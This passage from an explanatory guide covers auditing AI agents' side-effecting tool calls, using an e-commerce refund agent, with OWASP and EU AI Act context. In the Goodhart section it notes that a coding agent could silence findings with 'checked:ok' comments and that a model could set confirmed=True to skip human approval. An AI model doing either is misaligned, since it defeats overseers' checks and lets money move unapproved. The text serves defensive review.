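      - "stripe.Refund.create(charge=order.charge_id, amount=amount)"
    checks: []
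    missing:
      - no bounds on amount
      - no rate limit
      - no idempotency key
```

When a developer gives the agent a new power, such as sending refunds, and regenerates the file, the new entry appears in the pull request, where a reviewer can ask whether the agent needs it. Guarnelli calls the file "an inventory, not a score". The file is useful even if the list of missing guards is wrong, because the reviewer still learns what the agent can now do.

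A team should test a scanner on code known to be unsafe before letting it block merges. AInauten's summary of the CodeQL 2.26.0 release recommends this for CodeQL's new prompt-injection rules. The shop could write versions of `issue_refund` that have no amount limit and call Stripe directly, through a helper function, or through a class method. If any version passes the check, reviewers still have to look for that pattern themselves.

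Scanning only the changed files saves time but can miss problems that a change causes elsewhere. If a developer deletes a check from a shared helper, the scanner won't re-examine the tools that relied on that check, because their files haven't changed. A nightly scan of the whole repository can catch the problem if the scanner follows calls into the helper. Neither kind of scan will detect that an administrator has relaxed a gateway rule or switched to a different model.

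### When the count becomes a target

A build rule gives developers a reason to make findings disappear, which they can do without fixing the agent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a stake in improving it.

The easiest way to lower the unguarded rate is to add comments. The developers of the projects in the June scan could cut it from 83% to zero by adding 553 `checked:ok` comments, without changing what any agent can do.

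A useful comment names someone who is responsible for the guard, links to the rule, and identifies a test:

```python
# checked:ok — gateway limits refunds to $50
#   owner: head of payments
#   policy: infra/gateway/refunds.cedar
#   test: tests/deployment/test_refund_limit.py
```

Diplomat-agent doesn't require these details, so the team would need to write a short script to reject comments without them. The link should lead to the rule itself rather than to a general page about the gateway. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes settings that always let an agent use a tool if nobody has written a rule for it, so a comment that says "protected by GitLab governance" could refer to no restriction at all. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a control layer that keeps its rules in text files, which are easy to link to.

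The test should send a forbidden request through the real gateway and check that no money moved:

```python
def test_gateway_blocks_large_refund():
    reply = gateway.call("issue_refund",
                         order_id=TEST_ORDER, amount=5_001)
    assert reply.denied
    assert stripe_test_refunds(TEST_ORDER) == []
```

The second assertion would catch a gateway in log-only mode. The test order has to be worth more than $50, or Stripe's cap could cause the rejection. The team also needs a test that a permitted refund succeeds, because a broken gateway that rejects everything would pass the first test.

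A developer can also add a validator that blocks almost nothing:

```python
if amount is None:
    raise ValueError("amount required")
```

Adding a validator could take the refund function off the unguarded list while still letting the model refund any amount that Stripe accepts. A test can catch this by trying an amount that the shop's rules forbid, such as one cent above the order total. A reviewer can then delete the validator and run the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them depends on the validator.

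Confirmation steps allow a subtler version of the same trick. Suppose a developer adds a `confirmed` argument and makes the code refuse the refund unless it is true. The model fills in the arguments, so it can set `confirmed=True` without a person's approval. Barke and Murali's example specifications for agents include a better rule, which requires the call to carry an unused token from an earlier confirmation request. The approval service should issue the token only after a person approves the specific refund. A tester can check the rule by sending an invented token, a used one, and one issued for a different amount.

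Developers can also lower the percentage of unguarded functions by adding guarded ones. If eight of 12 functions are unguarded, the rate is 67%. Adding eight trivial functions that validate their input and write to a log table lowers it to 40%, though the original eight are still unguarded. Moving a dangerous function to another repository, or to a folder that the scanner skips, lowers both the count and the rate. A team should therefore report both, and ask for an explanation whenever an entry disappears from the inventory. If the build rule uses the committed inventory as its baseline, someone other than the developer should approve changes to that file. Otherwise, a developer could add a dangerous function and accept it into the baseline in the same pull request.

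Coding agents make this more likely because they can respond to a failed check automatically. Pogorelec reports that GitHub's Copilot coding agent scans the code it writes and tries to fix any problems the checks flag. An agent told only to make the build pass could add a `checked:ok` comment as easily as a real limit. A team can let an agent propose such a comment but require the named owner to approve it.

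### The OWASP list for agentic applications

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) published a list of ten risks for agents on 10 December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. This list is separate from OWASP's list for language-model applications and includes agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. Each risk comes with examples, attack scenarios and advice on prevention, according to Giskard (2025).

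TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the main recommendations as strict input validation, least privilege, human oversight and "least agency", meaning an agent gets only the autonomy its task requires. An inventory is probably the most useful part of a scan for applying least agency. If the support agent can call seven functions with side effects and its job needs four, the shop can remove the other three. A scan can also show that validation or approval code exists, but not that it works.

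Scanners often label their findings with OWASP codes, and these labels can mislead. Guarnelli's scanner uses the code ASI-01 for "excessive agency" and applies it to side effects with no authentication check. In OWASP's list, ASI01 is agent goal hijack. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* explains that in this attack, injected instructions or poisoned content redirect an agent's goals. The scanner applied its ASI-01 label to 576 of the 669 functions in the June scan, but this doesn't mean that an attacker could hijack them. It also applied ASI-02, for tool misuse, to all 669, so that label can't help a reviewer decide which to read first.

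A company can't show that it complies with the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications by passing a scan. The list describes risks and has no audit procedures or criteria for evidence, according to an unofficial summary, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*. A company can instead report which risks it considered, which guards it relies on for each, and how it tested those guards.

### The EU AI Act

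The EU AI Act applies most of its technical requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A shop's refund agent probably isn't one. It would still come under Article 50, which requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. A scan for unguarded tool calls doesn't show whether the agent meets that requirement.

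For high-risk systems, a scan can be one piece of evidence among several:

| Part of the Act | What it requires | What a scan could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management, with tests against measures chosen in advance | A list of actions to assess and test |
| Article 12 | Automatic recording of events | Evidence that the code writes logs, if the scanner checks for this |
| Article 14 | Effective human oversight | The location of approval steps |
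| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Possible flaws to investigate |
| Annex IV | Technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports | One of those reports |

Such evidence is of limited use for the human oversight requirement. Article 14 covers whether the people in charge can understand the system, stop it, and stay aware of their tendency to trust its output too much. An approval prompt in the code doesn't show that they can, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

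Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, Article 50 and most of the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act, since older guides may give outdated dates.

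### A one-page report on the refund agent

In the following invented report, the shop runs its refund tools on an MCP server behind a gateway and keeps the server's code in the repository it scans.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Commit `4f2c9e1`, scanned on 1 December 2026 |
| Scanner | diplomat-agent 0.5.0, default settings, no parsing errors |
| Denominator | 12 functions with a side effect on the scanner's list, outside test and example folders. The model can call seven of them |
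| Guard definition | Scanner: any of its six kinds of check. Reviewer: a check that stops calls the shop's written rules forbid |
| Scan result | Eight unguarded, three partially guarded, one guarded |
| Precision | The reviewer read all 12. Seven of the eight unguarded functions had no adequate check in the code. The other had one in a class method that the scanner doesn't follow. Two of the remaining four functions had inadequate checks |
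| Outside guards checked | The gateway limits `issue_refund` to $50 and is in enforcing mode. It has no rule for `close_complaint`. Stripe limits total refunds to the original charge |
| Runtime tests, 2 December | The gateway blocked 30 of 30 varied requests above $50 through `issue_refund`. A $40 refund for an item the customer had kept went through. So did a $300 refund through `close_complaint` |
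| Not checked | The delivery company's MCP server, and how often the production model would request a forbidden refund |
| Permitted claim | The gateway blocked every tested refund above $50 through `issue_refund`. The server still allows larger refunds through `close_complaint`, and small refunds that break the returns policy. The results don't give a rate of incidents |

With only 12 functions, the reviewer could read them all. For a larger repository, the reviewer could check a random sample, and the report should give the sample size and a confidence interval. If 30 of 40 sampled findings were right, for example, the precision would be 75%, with an interval of about 60 to 86%. The runtime result is also uncertain, since 30 blocks out of 30 only support a rate of at least about 90%.

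The shop can limit refunds made through `close_complaint` by adding one rule to the gateway. A new scan would still report eight unguarded functions out of 12, but the gateway would block the refund in a repeat of the $300 test.

A headline should claim only what the scan measured. The launch notice for the scanner *diplomat-agent* on Product Hunt said that 76% of tool calls with real-world side effects "had zero runtime protection". The scanner never ran the agents, so it couldn't have measured their protection at runtime.

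| Badly worded | Defensible |
|---|---|
| 76% of AI agents' tool calls have zero runtime protection | In 16 open-source repositories, a code scan recognised no guard in 76% of functions with side effects |
| Two thirds of our support agent's actions are unprotected | Tests find no $50 limit on one of our support agent's two refund tools |
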